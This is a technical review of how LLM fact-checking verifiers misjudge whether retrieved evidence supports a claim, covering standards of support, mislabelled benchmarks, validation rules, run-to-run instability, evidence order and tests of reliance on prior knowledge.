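# Errors LLM Verifiers Make When Judging Whether Retrieved Evidence Supports a Claim

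## Defining what counts as support

In fact-checking with large language models (LLMs), a verifier is the model that reads a claim and some retrieved passages and decides whether the passages support the claim. Whether its verdict is wrong depends on the definition of support, which differs between published datasets. Take the claim "Shakira is Canadian". The relevant Wikipedia sentence calls her a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer and record producer, and does not mention Canada. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims with evidence from Wikipedia, advised annotators to label the claim "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a successor dataset, treated the same sentence as refuting the claim. A verifier that answers "refuted" is therefore correct under the FEVEROUS guideline but wrong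 under FEVER's.

A verifier's developers therefore have to write down a rule for what counts as support before they count errors. The rule must specify how much the verifier may infer from the evidence packet (the passages it receives for one claim) and which outside facts it may use. It must also specify what the verifier returns when the packet covers only part of a claim, and when a mismatch counts as a contradiction.

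### Inference and background knowledge

A starting definition of support comes from natural language inference, the research task of labelling text pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither. A text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the text. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) divides entailment into explicit and implied. Explicit entailment follows from wording and grammar, through synonyms, paraphrase or a pronoun that refers to a name. Implied entailment also requires a further step, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge, the conventions of conversation or interpreting a figure of speech. The paper puts the implied share at 9.33% in SNLI and 3.68% in MNLI, two widely used datasets. A small classifier trained on these datasets gets few examples of the inferences that readers make without noticing, so a team that replaces it with a large language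 model probably also loosens its standard for support.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, instead define support by a reader's judgment. Evidence P supports a claim s if a generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to P, s". In one of their examples, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968), and the claim is that he was 25 when it came out. They accept the claim. To reach it, the reader has to subtract the dates but also, as they point out, to know that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums, in order to tell whose album "his album" is. A verifier therefore can't rely literally on the evidence alone, because it needs some knowledge of the world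 to understand that evidence.

Most definitions of support fit one of two standards. Under a strict standard, the verifier may paraphrase, resolve references within the packet and do arithmetic on figures in the packet, but every other fact it relies on must appear there. Under a permissive standard, it may also use common knowledge and accept what an ordinary reader would take the passage to imply. This distinction differs from the one between explicit and implied entailment, because even a strict verifier should accept some implied claims. Harrison's age, for example, is implied because it takes a reasoning step, but a strict verifier should accept it because both dates are in the packet.

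FEVER defines support fairly strictly. Its annotators had to decide whether the sentences they had selected gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true", without using their own world knowledge. Thorne and colleagues worried about claims such as "David Beckham was with United". An annotator will readily accept a sentence about his playing for Manchester United as evidence, although "United" could refer to many other things on Wikipedia, including an airline. *CFEVER* (2024), a similar Chinese dataset, is stricter. If a claim mentioned the Middle East and the evidence mentioned only Iraq, annotators had to add a sentence from the page on Iraq, even if the connection was common knowledge. This is laborious, but it puts the assumption in the evidence, where a reviewer can see it.

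The strict rule is hard to follow, even for people who believe in it. In their introduction, Thorne and colleagues say that the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." It does so only if the reader already knows that Hawaii is not part of Fiji.

There is also a good case for the permissive standard, because people write for readers who share their knowledge, and a verifier that requires a citation for the location of Iraq will reject many claims that nobody disputes. But common knowledge has no clear boundary. Rashkin and colleagues give an example in which the evidence lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*, and the claim states the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The total is correct, but the reader must know that those three films make up the trilogy, and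 Rashkin and colleagues note that this knowledge varies from person to person. A developer who chooses the permissive standard would do well to list the kinds of background knowledge it allows, such as geography, the calendar and common abbreviations, and to exclude outside facts about the particular people and events in the claim.

### Attribution and truth

Suppose a packet's only passage wrongly dates *Wonderwall Music* to 1970, and the claim gives the same year. "Supported" is the correct verdict if the question is about attribution, meaning whether the packet establishes the claim, but it is an error if the question is whether the claim is true. If a claim is true but the packet never addresses it, the attribution verdict should be "not enough information", though a truth-checker may rightly pass the claim.

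The main argument for holding the verifier to the retrieved passages is that readers can check those passages but cannot check the model's memory. If the verifier fills a gap from its training and marks the claim "supported", the citation no longer backs the claim, and the retrieval failure goes unnoticed. The model's memory also goes out of date. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately judge support only against the source. They treat it as a given reference, do not assess factuality, and leave the source's quality to other measures.

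Leaving the truth of the evidence to other measures is fine if such measures exist. Retrieval returns whatever the index holds, including outdated pages and errors that one site copied from another. People consult a fact-checker to learn whether a claim is true, so a system that labels a false claim "supported" because one bad page repeats it fails them, even if it read the page correctly. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reflects this view in its scoring, which credits a verifier for keeping a correct belief when the evidence is false. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) goes further by removing the evidence and testing, on nine datasets, how well claims can be judged from the model's own knowledge.

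Much of the disagreement over letting a verifier override the retrieved evidence depends on whether another part of the system vets the sources. If it does, a verifier that overrides the evidence repeats that work where nobody can inspect it. Without such vetting, a verifier that relies only on the evidence passes every bad source on to the reader. When a verifier does reject the evidence, an observer can't tell whether the model used correct information or an outdated fact, which is a real danger with anything that happened after its training.

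The cleaner design returns an attribution verdict based only on the retrieved evidence and separately flags conflicts between that evidence and the model's prior knowledge. Test data also need to separate support from truth. A benchmark whose labels record truth will mark an attribution verifier wrong whenever it correctly reads false evidence. Under the attribution definition, false support means a verdict of "supported" when the evidence does not establish the claim, even if the claim is true.

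### Claims that the packet supports in part

Aly and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the evidence verifies every part of it, but as refuted if the evidence contradicts any one part. One of their examples credits the screenplay of the film *Red Sundown* to Martin Berkeley, from a story by Lewis B. Patten, and adds three pen names that Patten used. The film's page covers the two credits, but only Patten's page covers the pen names. If retrieval misses Patten's page, the verdict has to be "not enough information", even though the evidence verifies most of the claim.

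Some schemes include a middle grade. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews against the manuscript, has a "Partially Supported" label. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human and model judges over 45 submissions on 36 topics and found that they disagreed mainly on partial support. When an independent human and Llama 3.1 reviewed disputed cases, both agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judge. Some of the original human errors came from careless reading. One person's "partial" labels are therefore not a fully reliable standard for scoring a verifier.

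Splitting each claim into single facts removes much of the need for a middle grade, but the fragments lose their context. "He was 25 years old" is unusable on its own, and Rashkin and colleagues note that "George Harrison was 25 years old" is no better, because it omits the date and he was 25 for only one year. They judge the full meaning of the sentence in its context, and a program that splits claims must do the same by writing names and dates back into every piece. A team that keeps the middle grade must say how it counts in a two-way score. Counting it as "supported" would excuse every overlooked detail. The FEVEROUS rule, under which one unverified piece blocks support, is the safer default wherever a false claim does harm.

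### Silence and contradiction

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) has language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and then audits the claims. Its verifier, gpt-4.1-nano, may return "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, or addresses only part of it, the verdict is "insufficient".

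The prompt includes three examples. A claim that a school opened in 1920 is labelled "refuted" when the evidence gives the year as 1850. The same claim is labelled "insufficient" when the evidence is that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes. A claim that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum is also labelled "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't mention the Bauhaus. Saeed and Razniewski argue that without the rule, a model confuses "does not mention" with "refutes" and inflates the count of false claims.

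In addition to the prompt, they use software that searches the explanation behind each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" or "not specified", and changes the verdict to "insufficient" when it finds one. This changed 2.3% of the initial refutations, so the instruction and its examples had not prevented every error of this kind. The search is crude, though, and can overturn a valid refutation, such as one explained by saying that the page "gives 1850 and does not mention 1920".

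The model and a human checker also agreed least often on "refuted" verdicts. With Wikipedia evidence, they agreed on 81.8% of "refuted" items, compared with 87.9% of "supported" items and 93.9% of "insufficient" items, with 33 items per verdict. With web evidence, they agreed on 70% of ten "refuted" items. These numbers are rough, since 81.8% agreement would mean 27 shared "refuted" verdicts out of 33, but the reported human total for that class is 24.

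Aly and colleagues instead treat the claim that Shakira is Canadian as refuted. Requiring an explicit contradiction produced labels that seemed forced to them, because her article gives readers no reason to think she is Canadian. They therefore asked annotators, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" If the annotator answered "yes", the claim was labeled refuted. They concede that the answer depends partly on what the annotator expects a Wikipedia page to contain, though they report very high agreement where annotators had picked identical evidence.

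Their argument holds where the source would have mentioned the fact if it were true. The first line of a biography usually gives nationality, but a paragraph that a search engine cut from the middle of the page usually does not, and the verifier often cannot tell which it has. This favours the LLMpedia rule as a default for retrieved passages. The rule still requires some background knowledge, such as that a school has only one founding date, so 1850 and 1920 conflict, while a singer may have two nationalities. It helps to state in the instructions which properties can have only one value.

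### When the labels themselves are in doubt

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how much unsettled standards and plain mistakes affect benchmark scores. They drew on 14 public benchmarks in which a model must say whether a statement is attributable to a document. They first used a language model to remove the statements that could not be checked as written, about 42% of the candidates, then used a text-overlap filter to remove another 3% that nearly copied the document. After balancing the two labels and removing duplicates, they had 1,749 items.

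o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B then judged every item. At least one of them disagreed with the human label in 40% of cases. Next, GPT-4o-mini checked the written reasoning behind these verdicts in three separate judging roles, assessing whether it was complete, whether it logically fit the verdict and whether each step was sound. Only the 344 items that passed all three checks (19.7% of the set) went on to human review.

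Two authors read each of the 344 items and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. They initially agreed on 52.4%, then revisited disagreements that might have come from one annotator's mistake. They finally classed 117 items as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as model errors. The model was therefore clearly wrong in only about one in five cases where it contradicted the benchmark and its reasoning passed the three checks.

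Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by main cause:

- Contextual, 37.7%: the document leaves something out, such as a person's full name, or refers to it only indirectly.
- Linguistic, 29.6%: a phrase or sentence allows more than one reading.
- Knowledge, 20.1%: the verdict depends on a fact outside the document, for instance that a certain phonetic symbol stands for the Spanish ñ.
- Numerical, 10.1%: the verdict depends on rounding, as when the document has 1000.3 and the statement 1000.

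The remaining 2.5% fit none of these. The ambiguous items became a dataset called GrayFacts, and the rest, with corrected labels, became ClearFacts. This clean-up changed the models' ranking. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores (a balance of precision and recall) for the two labels. The general models received no examples. MiniCheck is a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this task.

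| Verifier | Before clean-up (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| MiniCheck 7B (2024) | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| o1 (December 2024) | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 32B (2025) | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B (2025) | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |

MiniCheck ranked above o1 on the original labels but below it on the corrected ones. Models released in the second half of 2026 do not appear to have ClearFacts scores yet.

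The corrected labels are not neutral either, because models helped choose which labels people would re-examine. Annotators never saw an item if all four models made the same mistake as the benchmark. They read the model's argument before judging it, and they were encouraged to consult ChatGPT but warned not to trust it fully. The screening prompt was also permissive, since a statement only had to be "strongly implied" by the document. As one would then expect, the changes were mostly in one direction. The "not attributable" class shrank from about 870 items to 693, while the "attributable" class grew slightly. MiniCheck accepted 56% of the ambiguous items, while most of the general models accepted more than three quarters, so it may have fallen in the ranking partly because the standard shifted, and not only because errors were removed.

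Against the original labels, o1 scored 9.4 on GrayFacts and the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, both worse than random guessing. Selection probably explains much of this result too. Every item was included because some model had rejected its label, and similar models will tend to reject it again. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways, which is also plausible. Stronger evidence of real ambiguity is that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on only 69.2% of GrayFacts, compared with 85.3% of ClearFacts.

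About 16% of the items in the collection are mislabelled or ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the 14 benchmarks as a whole, because they filtered and rebalanced the data and did not annotate all of it.

### Teaching the standard by example

Seo and colleagues also put nine examples in the prompt, three each for "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", with the reasoning written out. Scores on ClearFacts rose for 11 of the 12 general models. The best model, o1, went from 85.4 to 88.7, GPT-4o (August 2024) from 83.3 to 87.3, and Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9. Four other sets of nine, made the same way, gave similar results on the four models they tested. They attribute the gains to the examples showing where the task's edge cases lie, since an instruction alone can hardly cover them all.

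That is likely true, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the standard of support changed along with the examples. The prompt without examples was the permissive one, while the prompt with examples told the model to use only the document and to answer "not attributable" if any information was missing from it. The models' answers on GrayFacts reflect the stricter standard. Among the items that were ambiguous because they needed outside knowledge, o1 accepted 84.4% under the first prompt and 53.1% under the second, and o3-mini went from 81.2% to 43.8%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stricter wording alone, which a builder can easily check by running the strict instruction with and without the examples.

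Examples are a practical way to record the decisions this kind of verifier needs, and the most useful ones sit near the boundary between support and non-support. The table below works through six. Both verdicts on the Shakira example come from published guidelines, and the rest come from applying the strict and permissive standards defined above. The two standards give different verdicts on four of the six examples. They give the same verdict on the weight claim, which Seo and colleagues classed as ambiguous, so a written rule can settle some cases that annotators call debatable. Even the permissive standard rejects the council vote claim, and Seo and colleagues counted o3-mini's acceptance of it as an error.

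| Claim | What the packet contains | Strict verdict | Permissive verdict | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakira is Canadian. | A sentence that calls her a Colombian singer | Not enough information: she could hold two citizenships | Refuted: the claim would mislead a reader of the packet | Thorne and colleagues; Aly and colleagues |
| The *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. | Running times of three named films: 178, 179 and 201 minutes | Not enough information: nothing identifies the three films as the trilogy | Supported: the sum is right and the link is common knowledge | Rashkin and colleagues |
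| Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer. | An account of a well-known fashion photographer called Richardson, with no first name | Not enough information: the first name is missing | Supported: the description fits him | Seo and colleagues |
| The betting company Paddy Power apologised for a tweet. | The company deleted the tweet; a spokesperson called it a joke and said that no offence was meant | Not enough information: an explanation need not be an apology | Supported: many readers would take it as one | Seo and colleagues |
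| The average American man weighs around 198 pounds. | An average of 197.9 pounds | Supported: "around" allows for the rounding | Supported | Seo and colleagues |
| The council unanimously approved closing an alley. | Favourable remarks from members, then "motion carries" | Not enough information: no count of votes | Not enough information: a bare majority also carries a motion | Seo and colleagues |

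## Separating judgement errors from retrieval and software errors

Once a team has written down what counts as support, it can mark a final verdict as wrong, but a wrong verdict does not show that the verifier misjudged the evidence. The search may have missed the decisive passage, or the software may have dropped it from the evidence given to the verifier. A later check may have replaced a correct verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces a fact-checker's errors through each of these stages.

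One claim from FEVER is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the annotated Wikipedia sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The verifier marked the passage as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but then put "supported" in the verdict field of its reply. A program checked the reply, found no supporting passage for that verdict, and changed the result to "not enough information".

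This claim counts as a success in the retrieval score but as a failure in the accuracy score. A developer who sees only the final abstention will probably try to improve the search, even though the packet already contained the evidence. The failure occurred because the verdict field did not match the reasoning, and the rule applied next could only abstain.

### Tracing a wrong verdict

Four checks locate an error of this kind:

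1. Save the evidence packet exactly as the verifier received it, with the passages in order, together with the full request and the raw reply.
2. Check whether the packet holds a complete set of annotated evidence. FEVER lists one or more alternative sets of sentences for a claim, and a packet P is complete if it contains every sentence of at least one set A (A ⊆ P). If something is missing, look for it in the store, then in the search results, to see where it was lost.
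3. Compare the verifier's raw verdict with the final one, after all the software checks.
4. Send the identical request again, several times, and see whether the verdict changes.

An error is a judgement error if the packet was complete and the raw verdict was already wrong. If the verdict changes when the same check is repeated, the verifier is unstable on that claim, and a single run is a poor measure of how it reads the evidence.

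The completeness check depends on the annotation. The benchmark's label can be wrong even when the packet is complete, and a packet missing some of the annotated evidence may still contain other evidence that is enough to judge the claim. FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" have no annotated evidence, so a person has to read those packets.

### Errors with the evidence already in the packet

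Pavlíček and colleagues used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (which adds claims written to defeat fact-checking systems), and 100 from AVeriTeC (a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web). Their verifier was Qwen3.5 9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model with weights compressed to 4 bits. Each packet held at most eight passages.

The first step was to make the search easy. The stores for the two Wikipedia datasets held only 46 and 52 passages, all chosen using the annotations, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own small store of the annotators' questions and answers. A single search put complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had complete evidence.

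The system still got 78 claims wrong. Sixteen were Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". Among the other 62, the software dropped evidence from two packets and four runs failed outright. The remaining 56 were wrong final verdicts on complete packets.

Many of these were abstentions. Thirty-four claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" ended with the verdict "not enough information", and 33 of them had complete evidence. The verifier itself abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which a validation rule changed to "not enough information".

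| What happened to the 33 claims | Number | Raw verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier abstained | 15 | Wrong |
| The verdict field contradicted the reasoning, as with Labor Day | 5 | Wrong |
| A review of who said what withheld the verdict | 8 | Right in 7 |
| No passage had the stance that the verdict required | 3 | Right |
| The verifier reported conflicting evidence without adequate passages on both sides | 2 | Wrong |

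The raw verdict was already wrong in eight of the 18 overturned cases. Together with the other 15, this means the verifier's own answer was wrong for 23 claims, while the rules changed a correct answer to a wrong one for ten. The split between 15 and 18 therefore does not separate judgement errors from software errors.

Not all of the 15 abstentions are clear mistakes. In one, a passage describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film and the claim describes it as a horror film. The label is "refuted", but a film can belong to two genres, so a verifier that may refute a claim only when the evidence is explicitly incompatible with it is right to abstain. Four more abstentions concern AVeriTeC claims that, according to the evidence, came from satirical or fabricated news. The annotators treated that origin as grounds for refutation, while the verifier's stated reason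 for abstaining was that the passages did not address the event itself. A written rule could settle both kinds of case. The verifier also failed to calculate a percentage from two counts in its packet, but that is an error even under a strict standard of support. Claude proposed the reading behind these descriptions, and no independent person validated it, but the counts of abstentions and overturned verdicts come directly from the saved replies.

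The scores also need some caution because the team used all 293 claims while developing the system. Its accuracy on unseen claims may differ, and nobody measured by how much. Two thirds of the claims in the AVeriTeC sample are labelled "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66%, one point more than the system. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct verdicts over the four labels, separates the two better. The system scores 57.6% on this measure, and the constant answer would score 25%.

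### Validation rules make errors of their own

The program that checked the verifier's replies applied four rules. Whenever a reply failed one, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

- Stance: a "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the verifier marked with the same stance, at a confidence of 0.6 or higher.
- Coverage: a "supported" verdict needs the verifier to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
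- Conflict: a verdict of "conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict.
- Attribution: if the claim contains a reporting phrase such as "said" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time.

The rules changed the verdicts on 24 of the 293 claims. Ten went from correct to wrong, five from wrong to correct, and nine from one wrong verdict to another. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

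The attribution rule caused most of the harm, intervening ten times and removing seven correct verdicts. It treated a claim about the first case of coronavirus in Milwaukee County as a quotation because the claim contained the word "declared". It also treated a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" as a quotation, because it matched "states" as a verb. Pavlíček and colleagues acknowledge that this trigger is a fixable defect, but from the final scores alone, its effect looked like a verifier abstaining too often.

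A program that worked out the verdict from the passage stances would have corrected the Labor Day reply and the other four replies of that kind, because all five had correct stances. In a separate test of ten verifiers, the same repair would have been right in 19 of 27 cases. Where a false "supported" does harm, treating a contradictory reply as a failed one and asking again is safer.

Replies that a program cannot parse should also be counted separately. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had language models compare pairs of answers and found that a program could not parse about 24% of the free-text verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Ayyagari then required the models to return the verdict in a fixed field. A pipeline that records unparseable replies as "not enough information" would make the verifier look more cautious than it is.

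### Ten verifiers on the same packets

Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten open models identical packets for the 293 claims to test whether these errors were specific to one model. The table shows accuracy after validation, how many of the 215 decisive claims ended in abstention, and the net change in correct verdicts caused by the rules.

| Verifier | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Abstentions (of 215) | Net effect of rules |
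|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 17 | +4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% | 37 | −4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 28 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 79.6% | 60.0% | 50 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 44 | −7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0% | 60.2% | 53.0% | 82 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 80.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 60 | +3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% | 43 | −2 |
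| Muse Glimmer 30B (August 2026) | 81.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 75 | −15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0% | 73.1% | 48.0% | 40 | −5 |

All ten verifiers abstained on decisive claims, the smallest model least often. Of the 476 abstentions, the verifiers made 391 themselves and the validation rules produced the other 85. Muse Glimmer had a net loss of 15 correct verdicts, mainly because it often reported low coverage alongside a "supported" verdict, which the coverage rule then overturned. A team that changes its verifier therefore has to retest its validation rules.

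These abstentions are weaker evidence of misjudgement than the 15 in the main run, because nobody checked whether these packets held complete evidence. At least seven of the ten models abstained on the same 26 claims, which could mean the claims were hard or the packets were inadequate. This run also used an earlier prompt and left out the attribution rule, so its scores can't be directly compared with those of the main run. None of the ten was a leading proprietary model.

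### What changes with a full evidence store

Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the original verifier on the same claims with realistic stores of 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and 55 million from archived web pages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 19.0 points on FEVER, 17.2 on FEVER 2.0 and 29.0 on AVeriTeC.

Nearly all the accuracy lost on Wikipedia came from claims labelled "not enough information", where the number of correct FEVER verdicts fell from 24 to 6 out of 34. Results barely changed on claims with annotated evidence. The system got 56 of 66 right on FEVER, compared with 57 in the small store, and 45 of 62 on FEVER 2.0, compared with 44. The saved packets therefore suggest that search failures do not explain all of the loss. The small stores had often held nothing about the subject of a "not enough information" claim, which made abstention easy. The full store held pages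 on the subject, and the verifier then returned "supported" or "refuted". Nobody checked whether those verdicts had a basis in the passages, so some may be judgement errors and others may reflect evidence that the annotators missed.

Retrieval on AVeriTeC was poor. Only 39 of the 99 claims with cited web pages had all those pages in the archive, and only six packets included a passage from every cited page. The evidence had also changed from the annotators' clean answers to raw page text, so the 29-point fall doesn't measure the effect of a larger store alone. Methods that let the model search repeatedly, using up to about eleven model calls per claim, did not recover the loss on any dataset.

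A rising score can be as ambiguous as a falling one. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) studied a FEVEROUS score that gives credit only when the label is correct and the submitted evidence includes a complete annotated set. When four trained classifiers received evidence from a better retrieval system, the score rose by 9.61 points, from 32.41 to 42.02, but label accuracy rose by only 1.96 points.

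To separate the gain from new labels from the gain from new evidence, they saved the labels and evidence from both retrieval systems and scored all four combinations. The old labels with the new evidence scored 40.33, so new evidence alone added 7.92 points and new labels added the remaining 1.69. In the reverse order, new labels alone added 0.53 points and new evidence added 9.08. Either way, most of the improvement came from the evidence submitted for scoring. The classifiers never answered "not enough information", so the proportions may differ for a verifier that does. Any team that saves its labels and evidence can repeat the calculation.

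### Identical requests, different verdicts

Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single-search run on the small stores. For each of the 293 claims, the verifier received exactly the same request as in the original run, at temperature zero (where the model always picks its highest-scoring next token) and with a fixed random seed. It still returned a different verdict for 20 claims. Seven verdicts went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only one claim on each dataset.

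Even at temperature zero, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a server may add in a different order when it processes a request alongside others. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

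Caching can have the same effect. Servers often keep the computation for the opening part of a prompt and reuse it for later requests. When *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) switched this reuse off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten configurations. The paper also compared cached and recomputed replies from Qwen2.5 7B (2024) on 500 school maths problems, using the same 4-bit format as Pavlíček's verifier. The replies differed on 45.4% of the problems, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. The model got 459 problems right with the cache and 453 without it. Pavlíček and colleagues saw similar reuse in their server logs but did not test whether it caused the 20 changes they observed.

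Repeated runs can also agree even when the verdicts are not stable. With the full stores, two of their runs gave identical replies for all 293 claims, but both differed from an earlier run on 32 verdicts. Spreading repeats over different days and server restarts therefore makes sense.

Large hosted models also change their verdicts between repeated runs. Ayyagari ran each comparison ten times at temperature zero on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user prompts. Verdicts changed at a rate of 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that on JudgeBench, another test of choosing between answers, a single run matched the model's majority verdict 98.9% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.6% for GPT-5.4, all released in 2026. These tests involve preferences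 between answers, and there appear to be no comparable figures for support judgements by hosted models from the second half of 2026.

### Small differences between systems

Run-to-run variation can easily be mistaken for a difference between two designs. One version of Pavlíček's system, which asked the model whether it needed another search, scored 5.4 points lower on FEVER 2.0 than the single-search version. Another, which planned its questions in advance, scored 4.3 points lower. Across all three datasets, 22 verdicts changed between right and wrong in these two versions, but in 21 of those cases the verifier had received the same request as in the single-search run, so the extra searching could not have caused those 21 changes.

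In the repeated small-store run, about four verdicts in every hundred changed between right and wrong. If each change is independent and equally likely to help or hurt, the accidental difference between two runs on 100 claims has a standard deviation of roughly √4 = 2 claims, or two percentage points. A four-point gap would therefore not be surprising even between identical systems. Pavlíček and colleagues also do not treat gaps of up to four points as evidence that one method is better.

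Repeating each run and averaging the scores reduces this noise, but it doesn't make up for a small set of claims. Suppose two systems differ in correctness on ten claims out of 100. The exact McNemar test, which checks whether such differences favour one system more than chance would, reaches the usual 5% threshold only if one system is correct on at least nine of the ten. Ayyagari found the same limit when ranking ten models with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The top places did not change over ten repeats, but he could not statistically separate four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, mostly because the benchmarks had too few prompts.

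A useful baseline for a new design is therefore the difference between two runs of the old system. If the new system differs from the old one by no more than that, the team can't yet attribute the difference to the new design.

### Order, position and length of the evidence

A model can give the same verdict on every run even when that verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats instability between runs as separate from a bias towards whatever comes first. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen3 8B (2025) matched its own majority verdict in 98.7% of runs on JudgeBench, but reversing the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of the items.

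The order of evidence may matter in a similar way. Pavlíček and colleagues compared two AVeriTeC runs in which the evidence packets contained the same passages for 99 of 100 claims, but in a different order for 31. Accuracy was 65% in one run and 61% in the other. Repeated runs also vary, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the order.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, directly controlled the position of the evidence and the length of the context. They gave five open models claims and annotated evidence from the FEVEROUS, HOVER and ClimateFEVER datasets, and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim. They then placed the evidence at 11 positions, from beginning to end, within unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, with total lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

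Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt. On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5 7B scored 82% with the evidence alone and 62% with no evidence, but only 52% when the evidence was surrounded by filler in the middle of the longest prompt.

Larger models were steadier, but their scores still varied with prompt length. With the evidence in the middle, Llama 3.1 70B (2024) fell from 83% at 2,048 tokens to 71% at 8,192. Qwen3 32B (2025) stayed between 76% and 83%, with its lowest score at 4,096 tokens and its highest at 16,384, so a longer prompt isn't always worse. All of these models predate 2026. An article about llamas is also easier to dismiss than the competing passages that a search returns.

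*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested competing evidence in question answering. Putting the correct evidence before the conflicting evidence notably helped Qwen3 8B and Open-Mistral 7B, but no single order helped every model. Reasoning models were generally less sensitive to the order, and o3-mini (January 2025) was the most stable.

Under the four checks above, an error caused by a passage's position in the packet counts as a judgement error, because the packet was complete and the raw verdict was wrong. Changing the software that assembles the packet may still fix it. To find out, a developer can shuffle the passages in the saved packets that led to wrong verdicts and run each order several times. If the verdict changes more often between orders than between identical requests, a shorter packet with the strongest passages first is worth trying before a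 different verifier.

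## Testing whether the verifier follows the evidence or its own prior knowledge

A correct verdict can also be misleading, because the verifier may not have used the retrieved evidence to reach it. A verifier that learned in training where the band Queen was formed can mark a claim about this "supported" from memory, and its accuracy score will be the same as if it had relied on the evidence.

To detect this, a tester keeps the claim fixed, changes the evidence and sees whether the verdict follows. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, give the example "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", which the first sentence of the retrieved document supports. Three tests apply to it:

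1. Claim only: send the claim without the document. Ask once for a verdict from general knowledge, to learn what the model already holds true. Ask again with the verifier's normal instructions and an empty packet.
2. Evidence ablation: run the verifier on the full document, delete the sentences it cites and send the rest with the same instructions.
3. Opposite evidence: rewrite the supporting sentence so that it contradicts the claim, for example by naming Manchester as the city. Remove any other mention of London, then ask again.

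A verifier that judges only attribution should abstain on the empty packet, abstain after the ablation if none of the remaining evidence supports the claim, and answer "refuted" when the document names Manchester. A verifier that relies on memory would return "supported" in all three cases.

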